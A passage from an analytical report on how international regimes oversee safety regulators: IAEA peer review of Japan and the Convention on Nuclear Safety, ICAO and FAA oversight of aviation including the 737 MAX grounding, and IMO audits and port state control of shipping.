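The official inquiries also criticised the regulator. A commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The IAEA's Director General reported in 2015 that people in Japan had widely assumed an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it, according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*.

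The 2007 team had noticed that assumption. It reported that Japanese law did not cover more severe accidents because the authorities thought preventive measures made the plants safe enough, but it treated this gap as a matter for further study.

The team's finding on independence looks more like a plain mistake, at least with hindsight. The IAEA's standard required a regulator to be effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear technology. NISA was part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the country's energy supply. That agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose minister signed reactor licences. The team knew all this and still decided that NISA met the standard. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety first in any conflict, but that requirement is reassuring only if someone can tell when the minister has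 failed to follow it.

The team got the impression that NISA overruled operators instead of listening to them, and suggested that the two develop more mutual trust and understanding. The Diet commission found nearly the opposite problem. Both may have been right, since a regulator can overrule operators on procedures and still hesitate to demand expensive changes.

Japan was apparently at fault over inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said that the 2007 mission had raised the weakness of inspections and that Japan never took action, according to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). So the review was too gentle about some of the worst problems, and when it did identify a problem clearly, nobody made Japan fix it. The lack of enforcement is easier to fix, for example with a compulsory follow-up mission. But a follow-up in 2010 would have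 checked Japan's progress against the 2007 findings, in which the mission had accepted NISA's position inside the ministry.

The IAEA never claimed to be certifying anything. The 2007 report describes IRRS as "a mutual learning mechanism", not an inspection or an audit. But a senior Swedish official who had helped to draft the Convention told GAO that states increasingly used such missions to measure each other's safety standards. A visit meant to provide friendly advice can therefore reassure outsiders more than it should.

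### Japan's later reviews

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), outside the energy ministry. The next IRRS mission, in January 2016, was larger, with 19 experts from 17 countries. The IAEA credited the reforms with giving the regulator clearer responsibilities and greater authority. The team leader, Philippe Jamet of the French regulator, said the NRA had demonstrated its independence and transparency, but he expected "significant challenges" in the years ahead, NucNet reported. Jamet had also given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission, when he worked for the IAEA.

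The 2016 team again found that inspections and staff skills needed strengthening. This time, Japan had carried out many of the recommendations and suggestions by the follow-up mission in 2020, and its inspectors could enter nuclear facilities unannounced at any time, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Japan had also introduced a systematic process for reviewing old regulations, which Morimoto and Sawada had called for in 2011. The follow-up team still wanted the NRA to finish introducing its new management system.

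Another mission visited from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the IAEA sent Japan its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) stated that the IAEA found a highly independent regulator with clear leadership, and that Japan has begun to act on the recommendations. Praise for independence is weak evidence by itself, because the 2007 team had also praised NISA's independence. The power to make unannounced inspections is better evidence, because anyone can check that change.

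The IRRS's 2007 findings about inspections in Japan had no apparent effect for nine years, while its 2016 findings led to new powers within about four. The same service did both reviews, but between them Japan had the Fukushima accident and set up a new regulator, the NRA, which wanted to show it was different from the old one. Peer review probably helped the NRA identify what to fix and argue for fixing it, but does not seem to have been able to create the desire to do so.

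### Switzerland's amendment

The accident also made some governments think that the Convention was too weak. Switzerland proposed changing Article 18 to require states to have plants designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of land outside the site. The change would also have applied this objective to existing plants to identify improvements, which was potentially the expensive part.

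The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. The American objections were partly procedural. An amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have, so it could take many years and leave neighbouring countries under different rules. This was a reasonable point, although the United States, with about a hundred ageing reactors, also had a financial reason to make it.

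The Vienna Declaration of February 2015 kept much of the Swiss objective but dropped the legal obligation. It says new plants should be able to prevent accidents and avoid large or early releases. States should also assess existing plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time, and their rules should take account of the IAEA's standards.

The declaration applied immediately to every party, including the United States and Russia, which might never have ratified the amendment. Governments have reported on the declaration's principles ever since. Supporters of binding rules can still fairly call the outcome a defeat.

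It is unclear how much those reports prove. In April 2026 the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety recorded that the national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles. They did not distinguish between countries, and because they decide by consensus, they would have found it very hard to record the opposite. The declaration has probably kept old reactors on the agenda at each review, which a stalled amendment would not have done. But it lets each state decide which improvements are practicable, and the published summary doesn't show which states have made any.

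### Who takes part

Reporting can only work if governments write reports and other governments read them. Of the 98 parties to the Convention, 13 sent no national report for the 2026 review meeting and 11 sent theirs late. Eleven did not attend the meeting, another eight attended but gave no presentation, and 33 asked no written questions. The parties acknowledged that incomplete participation limits the review's effectiveness, and noted that the presidents of the two previous meetings had raised the same problem.

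These figures look worse than they are, because none of the countries that stayed away or sent no report has a nuclear power plant, and of the 33 that asked no questions, only Mexico has reactors in operation. Some individual lapses are more worrying. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, sent its report after the deadline. Bangladesh was one of three parties that did not respond to the written questions they received. It is building its first nuclear plant, and newcomers were supposed to be among the main beneficiaries of the system.

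The absence of countries without reactors also matters, because an accident in another country could affect them and they can ask awkward questions without worrying about facing any in return. Many lack the staff to attend. In the 2009 survey, more than three quarters of respondents told GAO that a lack of resources had limited their ability to send people to all the country groups, which meet at the same time. The countries least able to attend may therefore include some of those with the most to gain from a frank discussion.

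### A plant outside its state's control

Ukraine took part in the 2026 review but still could not fully meet its obligations. Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022. Ukraine still has legal jurisdiction over the plant, and Energoatom, a Ukrainian state company, holds the licence under Ukrainian law. But Ukraine's regulator cannot freely inspect the plant or enforce its orders there.

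The Convention assumes that the government legally responsible for a plant can also give inspectors access to it. Other parties can question Ukraine about Zaporizhzhia, but Ukraine cannot see much of what is happening there or change it. Russia could change it, but asking Russia to report on the plant as its own would imply that the plant had become Russian. The parties could not agree on how to describe the situation.

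International bodies have helped in other ways. IAEA experts have been stationed at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022, though they can't give its staff orders. Some parties have voluntarily provided assistance to keep installations safe during the war. At the opening of the 2026 meeting, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called on countries to respect the agency's principles for nuclear safety during armed conflict and asked them to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere. His request is understandable if the rest of the review is to continue, but at Zaporizhzhia the political dispute is the main safety problem. Peer review can shame or persuade a government that has neglected a plant, but Ukraine already wants this one to be safe.

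### Europe's binding rules

The European Union has put some of the same ideas into binding law. In June 2009 it adopted a nuclear safety directive, based partly on IAEA documents and the Convention, and gave its members about two years to incorporate it into national law. If a member fails to do so, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, whereas the Convention has no comparable way to enforce its terms.

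After Fukushima, EU leaders asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the Union. Operators assessed how their plants would cope with extreme events such as earthquakes, floods and the loss of power or cooling. National regulators checked the results, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. The 2009 directive did not require this exercise, so governments acted under political pressure rather than a specific legal duty.

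A July 2014 amendment to the directive made later reviews compulsory. At least every six years, EU members must examine a common technical topic at their plants, invite the other members to review the results and publish the findings. The first topic was reactor ageing and the second was fire protection. The amended directive also contains a safety objective close to the one Switzerland wanted for the Convention. The objective applies in full to new plants and guides reasonably practicable improvements to existing ones. EU members had thus accepted in law much of what all the Convention's parties accepted only as a principle seven months later, in the Vienna Declaration.

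However, the binding EU rules mostly cover the review process. A member state cannot lawfully refuse to take part or to arrange any follow-up, but its own regulator still decides whether a particular reactor may run. Belgium and Germany were both subject to the amended directive when they argued about the Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2, but Germany had no power to shut either one.

The EU has had more direct success by making reactor closures a condition of membership. It required Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to close certain Soviet-designed reactors that Western experts considered unsafe, and they permanently shut all eight. The designs' weaknesses were already well known and all three countries belonged to the Convention, but GAO attributes the closures to the terms of membership. Russia, which also belonged to the Convention but was not trying to join the EU, was still running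 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type in 2010. Its regulators said that safety upgrades had made them acceptable. The comparison is imperfect, because the upgrades may have reduced the danger and Russia had more electricity to replace, but the three countries that closed their reactors risked losing EU membership if they refused.

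## How does aviation let states rely on each other's safety certificates?

An airliner on an international route needs the consent of every country it enters, because the Chicago Convention of 1944, reprinted in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), gives each state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. A state could use that power to inspect every foreign aircraft and retest every foreign pilot. This would make most international flights impractical, so the treaty's members agreed to accept one another's safety certificates on certain conditions. A state that stops trusting a certificate can still refuse entry. States have no similar power over foreign nuclear reactors, which can run for decades without their approval.

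### The bargain

Each state certifies its own crews and airlines and the aircraft on its register. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, adopts common standards under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention and publishes them in annexes. Article 33 requires members to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*, a guide by the training company Sofema Aviation Services, explains that aircraft and pilots therefore do not need a new certification in every country they fly into or over. One of the annexes has a similar rule for airlines' operating certificates.

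A state can depart from a standard if it finds full compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. Article 38 then requires it to notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO informs the other members. In a letter to governments, ICAO described the standards as having "conditional binding force", because they bind a state only where it has not notified ICAO of a difference. Unlike the IAEA's nuclear standards, ICAO's apply by default unless a state opts out in writing.

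Opting out can also restrict international flights. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft or a pilot falls short of the relevant standard, the certificate must record this, and the holder then needs permission from each foreign state it enters. A government can therefore choose a lower standard for itself, but it cannot make other governments accept aircraft or pilots certified under that standard.

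Mutual reliance on safety certificates depends on governments knowing and admitting where they fall short of international standards. About a third of ICAO's members still struggle to set up proper procedures for updating their aviation laws or regulations when the standards change. Some of them presumably differ from the standards without having told anyone. A certificate can also meet every formal requirement even if the authority that issued it hasn't inspected the airline for years.

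### Auditing the regulator

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. The programme audits the government authority responsible for aviation and does not directly examine airlines or airports. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related work in 187 member states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic.

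The auditors look at eight "critical elements" of a state's safety system. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares the average scores of 159 states in 2014 and 2024.

| Critical element | What the state has to do | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Pass an aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
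| 2. Regulations | Write detailed rules that conform to ICAO's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | Set up authorities with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Technical staff | Set minimum qualifications and provide training | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Equip inspectors and explain the rules to industry | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Check people and companies before they operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
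| 7. Surveillance | Keep checking them afterwards | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Get problems fixed in good time, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on elements 1 to 5, which cover the system a state has set up, but by only 3.7 on elements 6 to 8, which cover how the state uses it. States apparently find it much easier to pass laws and train inspectors than to make airlines fix problems.

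The scores come from a standard list of "protocol questions", which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The state's effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory. Suppose 40 questions don't apply to a country, for example because it doesn't design or build aircraft. If 510 of the remaining 750 are marked satisfactory, the score is 510/750, or 68 percent. If the country later proves to ICAO that it has fixed 30 of its 240 failures, the score rises to 540/750, or 72 percent.

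Every question has the same weight in this calculation. Singh's *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a set of training slides by an ICAO official, lists one question about whether the designers of flight procedures keep their documents and another about whether anyone checks the procedures for obstacles. Failing either question lowers a state's score by the same amount, though only the failure to check for obstacles is likely to cause a crash. ICAO now also calculates a separate score for priority questions, those with a significant effect on flight safety.

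The global average was 68.67 percent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 percent ten years earlier, and ICAO gives 69 percent for 2025. Individual countries' scores change much more. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, the score had risen in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO describes this as a tendency to improve, which seems generous. Changes this large suggest either that a regulator can get much better or worse within a few years, or that the result depends a good deal on the particular audit.

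An old score is not very useful, and many scores are probably old. ICAO carried out only 20 audits and other activities in 2025, with seven postponements. According to the programme's newsletter, ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the new head of the audit office sees a clear need to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO has not decided on any.

Between full audits, ICAO can send a shorter mission to check whether a state has fixed its earlier failures. Nigeria scored 70.12 percent in its 2023 audit and 91.45 percent after a mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Such a mission looks mainly at questions the state has already failed, so it is much more likely to raise the score than lower it. But ICAO has to see evidence before it closes a finding, so the rise is more credible than a government's own progress report.

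### When ICAO raises an alarm

ICAO flags some failures separately because they are too urgent to be averaged with others. It declares a *significant safety concern* when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The concern is about the regulator and doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe.

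Singh describes a state that had published landing and other flight procedures without any process for approving them. A foreign airline had designed some of them in 2013 using non-ICAO criteria and had strongly advised the authority to survey the obstacles around the airport, but nobody had done so. ICAO recommended that the state suspend all its instrument approach procedures until it had checked them.

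An ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss a concern that an audit team has raised. If the committee confirms it, the state has another 15 days to respond with evidence. If the response is not good enough, ICAO tells all the member states, and if the problem remains after 90 days, it tells the public. ICAO also publishes each state's scores in its online viewer, *USOAP Results*. In the nuclear regime, by contrast, the parties keep their country review reports to themselves.

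ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but once it has published a safety concern about a country, other governments can decide whether to keep accepting that country's certificates. After an audit of Thailand in January 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines within about two months. ICAO published its concern in June because, as Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports, the Thai aviation department had not adequately dealt with the audit's findings. Thailand replaced the department with a new authority, which rechecked the country's international airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

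### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

Using audits completed by the end of 2010, ICAO reported that the rate of effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates", as the Flight Safety Foundation quotes it. The correlation is plausible, but it doesn't show that better oversight caused the difference in accident rates. Richer countries can afford more inspectors, as well as newer aircraft and better-equipped airports. Accidents can also affect audit scores, since a bad crash may push a government into reforms that raise its next score.

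ICAO's audit report plots the actual number of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 against a projection of how many there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest pre-2000 level as traffic grew. The actual number is well below the projection, which ICAO credits partly to the audits, along with better technology and other oversight measures. But the projection assumes that flying would not have become any safer after 1999 without these changes, so it can't separate the effect of the audits from that of, say, better cockpit warning systems.

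A fairer test would compare countries that ICAO audited early with similar ones that it audited later, but even this might not settle the question because fatal accidents are now so rare. Airlines operated about 38 million flights in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, down from ten in 2024. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one accident killed 260 people. Most countries have no fatal accidents in most years, whatever their audit score. The audits have probably helped, but neither the correlation nor the projection supports a causal claim.

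### Losing access to the American and European markets

The United States makes its own assessments of foreign regulators. Before the US Department of Transportation gives a foreign airline a permit, it asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to evaluate the aviation authority in the airline's home country, normally through a visit. FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) explains that a Category 1 rating means the country meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight and a Category 2 rating means it does not. The rating applies only to flights to and from the United States and to flights that an American airline sells under its own code.

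Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but cannot expand them, according to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, an aviation safety reference page. An airline that doesn't yet fly there is in effect banned. The FAA rates the country rather than the airline. Some proposals for frontier AI would copy this approach by certifying whole jurisdictions.

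Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996 when the FAA reassessed it in October 2018. FAA officials discussed the results with the Costa Rican authority in February 2019, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2 later that year. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could continue any existing service to the United States. Costa Rica was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). The same list had Bangladesh in Category 2, so the threat of a Category 2 rating doesn't work on every country, or at least not quickly.

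Freezing an airline's routes because its government has too few inspectors gives the airline a commercial reason to complain to the government, which will probably listen to it more closely than to a visiting auditor. The freeze may still seem unfair if the airline is well run.

The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. In January 2004 a jet flown by the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. It then emerged that Switzerland had barred the airline from its airspace in 2002 over safety problems, while France had continued to let it in. A 2005 EU regulation created a common list of banned carriers, so that a ban now applies throughout the Union. The list can cover one airline or every airline that a country certifies. In 2007, for example, the EU banned all of Indonesia's airlines. It began to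 readmit them in 2009 and removed the last from the list in 2018.

The American and European decisions are unilateral, and they matter because so many airlines want to fly to those markets. A small country could hardly put the same pressure on the United States. Still, the measures fit the bargain in the Chicago Convention, because a state has to recognise another state's certificates only if they meet the minimum standard. The FAA checks foreign authorities against ICAO's standards rather than its own regulations. A downgrade is much harder to dismiss as protectionism because the country had agreed to the standard it failed.

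### The Boeing 737 MAX

These measures deal with weak regulators in other countries. The Boeing 737 MAX raised a harder problem, a mistake by one of the regulators that everyone else trusted.

The authority of the "state of design" approves each new type of aircraft before any country certifies individual planes. Article 33 doesn't oblige other countries to accept this approval, but most rely on it because they don't have enough engineers to repeat the work. For the MAX, the state of design was the United States. American law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's own employees, and the agency delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing.

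The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without pilot action in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. The pilots' manual did not explain the system. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had also accepted the design in 2017 without spotting the danger.

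On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air MAX flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with such a fault but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

| March 2019 | What the authorities did |
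|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia grounded their airlines' MAX aircraft, while the FAA said that the type was still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the EU and India were among those that suspended flights |
| 13 March | Canada closed its airspace to the MAX, and the United States grounded it a few hours later |

Normally, other authorities would have waited for the state of design to act. The FAA maintained until the third day that the available data gave it no basis for a grounding. The other authorities had no better data, but two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and they were less willing to let the type keep flying without an explanation. Each could act alone because it controlled its own airspace. No international body had to vote, which helped because the decision was urgent.

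Foreign regulators also trusted the FAA less when Boeing wanted to return the MAX to service. In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would approve the design changes without delegating any of the work, and would conduct its own broader review. That review covered MCAS, other flight controls, and how pilots would cope with several alarms at once. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. Canada also did its own review and test flights.

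The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. Canada and EASA followed in January 2021, with some conditions of their own. For example, both allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA's procedures did not include. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

EASA and Canada took about two months longer than the FAA to clear the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again, which seems a reasonable delay for an independent check of an aircraft whose crashes had killed 346 people. But few authorities could have done that check. Grounding an aircraft takes only a legal order, whereas checking its flight controls takes specialist engineers, test pilots and the manufacturer's cooperation. Most countries will have to keep relying on another authority's approval, and they are safer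 if at least two or three capable authorities check the same design.

ICAO's audits would probably not have found the fault, because they check whether an authority has and follows procedures for approving designs but don't reassess the designs. The IAEA's 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator had the same limit.

### Investigating without blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's rules on accident investigation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The reason is that a mechanic or pilot who expects the investigators' notes to be used in a prosecution has good reason to say as little as possible, which makes it harder to learn what went wrong.

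Under the annex, any inquiry into blame should be separate from the accident investigation. The state where the accident happened normally runs the investigation, through an authority that must be independent of the aviation regulator and others who might interfere. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. This protection is strong, but national courts differ in how they apply it.

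An aircraft's states of registration, design and manufacture, and the airline's own state, can each send an accredited representative to an accident investigation. The representative has access to the evidence and can bring technical advisers. American investigators therefore took part in both the Indonesian and the Ethiopian investigations of the MAX crashes. They had expertise that neither country could easily replace, but their own country had built and certified the aircraft.

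Investigators can still disagree under these rules. The American and French accident investigation agencies both complained that Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, said too little about the crew's actions. Ethiopia's government owned the airline, so each side could suspect the other of protecting its own interests. Annex 13 lets participating states comment on a draft report and ask for their comments to be published with the final version, which at least makes such disputes public. Other proceedings dealt with blame. For example, in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle an American criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

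Accident investigation is also the weakest of the eight subject areas that ICAO audits, with an average score of 56.1 percent at the end of 2024. Many states still lack adequate laws, procedures, money or staff for it. They can get some of what they need from other states, as Ethiopia did when it sent the crashed aircraft's flight recorders to France because it lacked the equipment to read them.

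## What happens in shipping when the responsible state is weak or unwilling?

A shipowner can choose which country regulates a ship by choosing where to register it. The owner of a nuclear plant cannot do this without building somewhere else, and an airline normally gets its certificate from the country where it has its main base. A government that regulates shipping strictly may therefore lose ships to one that doesn't. Other governments have responded mainly by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports, which seems to work fairly well for ships that need to visit those ports.

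### Choosing a regulator

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has national responsibility for it. Article 94 of the law of the sea convention, reprinted in the United Nations' *Extract from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982* (1982), requires each state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register, take measures to ensure safety at sea, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas that harm other countries or the marine environment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, provides the technical rules in conventions on subjects such as ship construction, fire safety, pollution and crew training. Flag states that join these conventions must survey their ships and issue certificates. The shipowner has prime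 responsibility for the ship, as the operator does for a reactor.

Article 91 lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag. It also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out that international law doesn't define this link. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the lack of a genuine link did not entitle other states to refuse to recognise a ship's nationality. Under Article 94, a government that thinks a flag state is neglecting a ship may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate its own conduct.

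Open registries accept ships from foreign owners and charge them fees. Some registries have little connection even with the country whose flag they sell. Companies based in Virginia, for example, run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Registries have a commercial reason to be lenient, because an owner who dislikes an expensive repair order can threaten to move the ship to another flag.

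Large oil spills have repeatedly drawn attention to weak or unwilling flag states. i-law's *Ship Registration*, a legal textbook, recounts that IMO set up a subcommittee on flag states in 1992, three years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. After the tanker *Prestige* was lost off Spain in November 2002, Greenpeace, the World Wide Fund for Nature and the international transport workers' federation asked the UN for a task force on the missing "genuine link" between ships and their flag states. A United Nations report notes that the General Assembly also invited IMO and other agencies to clarify the link's role. A strict definition would have threatened the business of some of the largest registries, which may explain why governments put more effort into checking how flag states perform than into defining the link.

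### The IMO's audits

In 2006, IMO began auditing member states that volunteered, and the audits became a treaty obligation in January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. IMO (2026) announced in August that it had completed the first compulsory round, which covered 168 states, or 94 percent of its members. The second round begins in July 2027, under revised rules that IMO (2025) adopted in December.

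The auditors examine the government's work as a flag, port and coastal state. They check whether it has put the conventions into national law and whether it enforces that law, investigates accidents, and supervises any private organisations that inspect ships on its behalf. Governments nominate the auditors and the IMO's Secretary-General chooses a team, but the state under audit has to agree to the team's members. The auditors record a breach of a mandatory requirement as a "finding" and a weakness under a non-mandatory part of the standard as an "observation".

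The state has 90 days after receiving the agreed interim report to submit a plan to address the findings, and should carry it out within three years of the audit. The auditors then check the results, normally from documents. Other member states can read the final report, the plan and the follow-up, but the public can read them only if the state agreed before the audit. Under the revised rules, IMO will also publish a chart showing how far each state has implemented the audit standard. IMO will still publish much less than ICAO does about aviation authorities.

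The rules set no penalty for a state that fails to carry out its plan. At a workshop in Lagos, IMO official William Azuh complained that none of 20 African states audited since 2016 had completed its plan, although the time for follow-up had passed. He said IMO had been "literally begging" governments to report their progress and was willing to help them, but that they had to ask, according to Ships & Ports' *IMO slams Nigeria, 19 others for failure to correct maritime audit deficiencies*. Some of the 20 presumably lacked money and staff, and an audit that leads to technical assistance could help them, but it does much less for a government that prefers a lenient registry.

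The revised rules are meant to concentrate auditing effort on weaker states. A state qualifies for a shorter audit if it averages at least 70 percent on three measures: its answers to a questionnaire, its own comparison of its laws with the conventions, and the share of earlier findings and observations it has corrected. A state with 93 and 80 percent on the first two would qualify after correcting only 40 percent of its earlier findings and observations, since its average would be 71. Even in a shorter audit, the auditors cannot skip any section of the standard that still has an outstanding finding.

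### Control in port

A foreign ship in port is within the port state's territory, so the port state can inspect it and prevent it from leaving, even if the flag state objects. The main IMO conventions also require port states not to treat ships more favourably because their flag state hasn't joined. A flag state therefore can't exempt its ships from the rules by staying out of a convention.

Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. It has 28 members, including Russia, which the others suspended in May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover other regions, and the United States Coast Guard runs its own system.

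Each ship has a risk profile before it arrives, based on its type, age and inspection history and on the records of its flag, its managing company and the organisation that certified it. Inspectors check high-risk ships more often than low-risk ones. In port, an inspector checks the certificates and the ship's general condition, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. A ship with a serious deficiency is detained until the crew or owner has fixed it, or until the ship can sail to an agreed repair yard. If the same ship is detained repeatedly, leaves without permission or never reaches the yard, the members can ban it from all their ports.

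Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 60 percent of them, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times and imposed 19 bans. Fire safety was the largest category of deficiency. Most bans apply to ships that had several chances to improve. Of the 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 were for failing to go to the repair yard and one was for leaving while detained.

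The detention rate was 4.18 percent, which the Paris MoU considers worryingly high. It was 2.99 percent in 2019 but close to 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, so the trend is less clear than the comparison with 2019 suggests. In the Asia-Pacific, the Tokyo MOU reported a three-year rise in under-performing ships. The detention rate around the Black Sea reached 6.78 percent, its highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

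### Grading the flags

The Paris MoU also grades flag states, using three years of inspections. It takes a detention rate of 7 percent as its yardstick and allows for chance. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07*N* × 0.93)

The formula for the white-list limit subtracts the last two terms instead of adding them, and flags between the two limits are on the grey list. Tanzania, for example, had 59 detentions in 205 inspections from 2023 to 2025. Seven percent of those inspections would be about 14 detentions, and the formula puts the black limit at about 21.

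| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate (%) | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7 | 60 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 | 433 | White |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1 | 5 | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3 | 35 | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8 | 21 | Black |
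| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9 | 15 | Black |

Tunisia has a worse rate than Saint Kitts and Nevis but a better grade, because 31 inspections are too few to rule out bad luck. The rates also don't show what share of each country's fleet is unsafe, since inspectors look for risky ships.

The three large open registries in the table, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, accounted for 35 percent of the inspections in 2025. All three are on the white list, so an open registry is not necessarily a bad one. Owners who trade with Europe want low-risk status because it brings fewer inspections, and a ship can have that status only if its flag is on the white list. Panama would have lost its place on the list at about 370 detentions, so it has a good reason to remove its worst ships. Port inspections can make registries compete on quality as well as leniency, at least for owners who need European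 ports.

For low-risk status, the flag state must also show that IMO has audited it. This gives governments a commercial reason to accept an audit, but not to do well in it, because the condition requires only that the audit took place. All 40 flags on the white list had met the condition by July 2026, so it currently excludes none of them.

The Paris MoU bans individual ships, whereas the European Union can ban every airline that a country certifies. Banning individual ships is fairer to careful owners under a bad flag, but it puts less pressure on the flag state's government. Tanzania and Togo, which were among the 20 African states that Azuh criticised, are still on the Paris black list.

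### Do the inspections make ships safer?

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used Poisson models to analyse deficiency counts in 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. They also followed up 874 repeat inspections and found that ships had 63 percent fewer reported deficiencies at the next inspection.

This is a large effect, but some of the fall might have happened anyway. A ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time, and an owner with a very bad ship may avoid returning to Sweden. Fewer deficiencies also may not mean fewer accidents, because an owner may fix the items on an inspector's list without maintaining the rest of the ship any better.

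*Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several port control regimes with casualty records from three sources over six years, and used logistic regression to estimate how inspections affected the probability of a casualty. It found a measurable effect for very serious casualties but not for less serious ones. The very serious cases matter most, but it is a little odd that better maintenance would not also prevent smaller accidents. Records of minor accidents may be less complete, which could explain the difference.

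Inspectors also miss many of the ships that later have accidents. According to TradeWinds, researchers found that more than 70 percent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port state inspection that year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many safe ships went uninspected, and the pandemic had reduced inspections. More usefully, the researchers found that better risk prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Their model relied less on past detentions and more on the characteristics of ships that had been in serious incidents.

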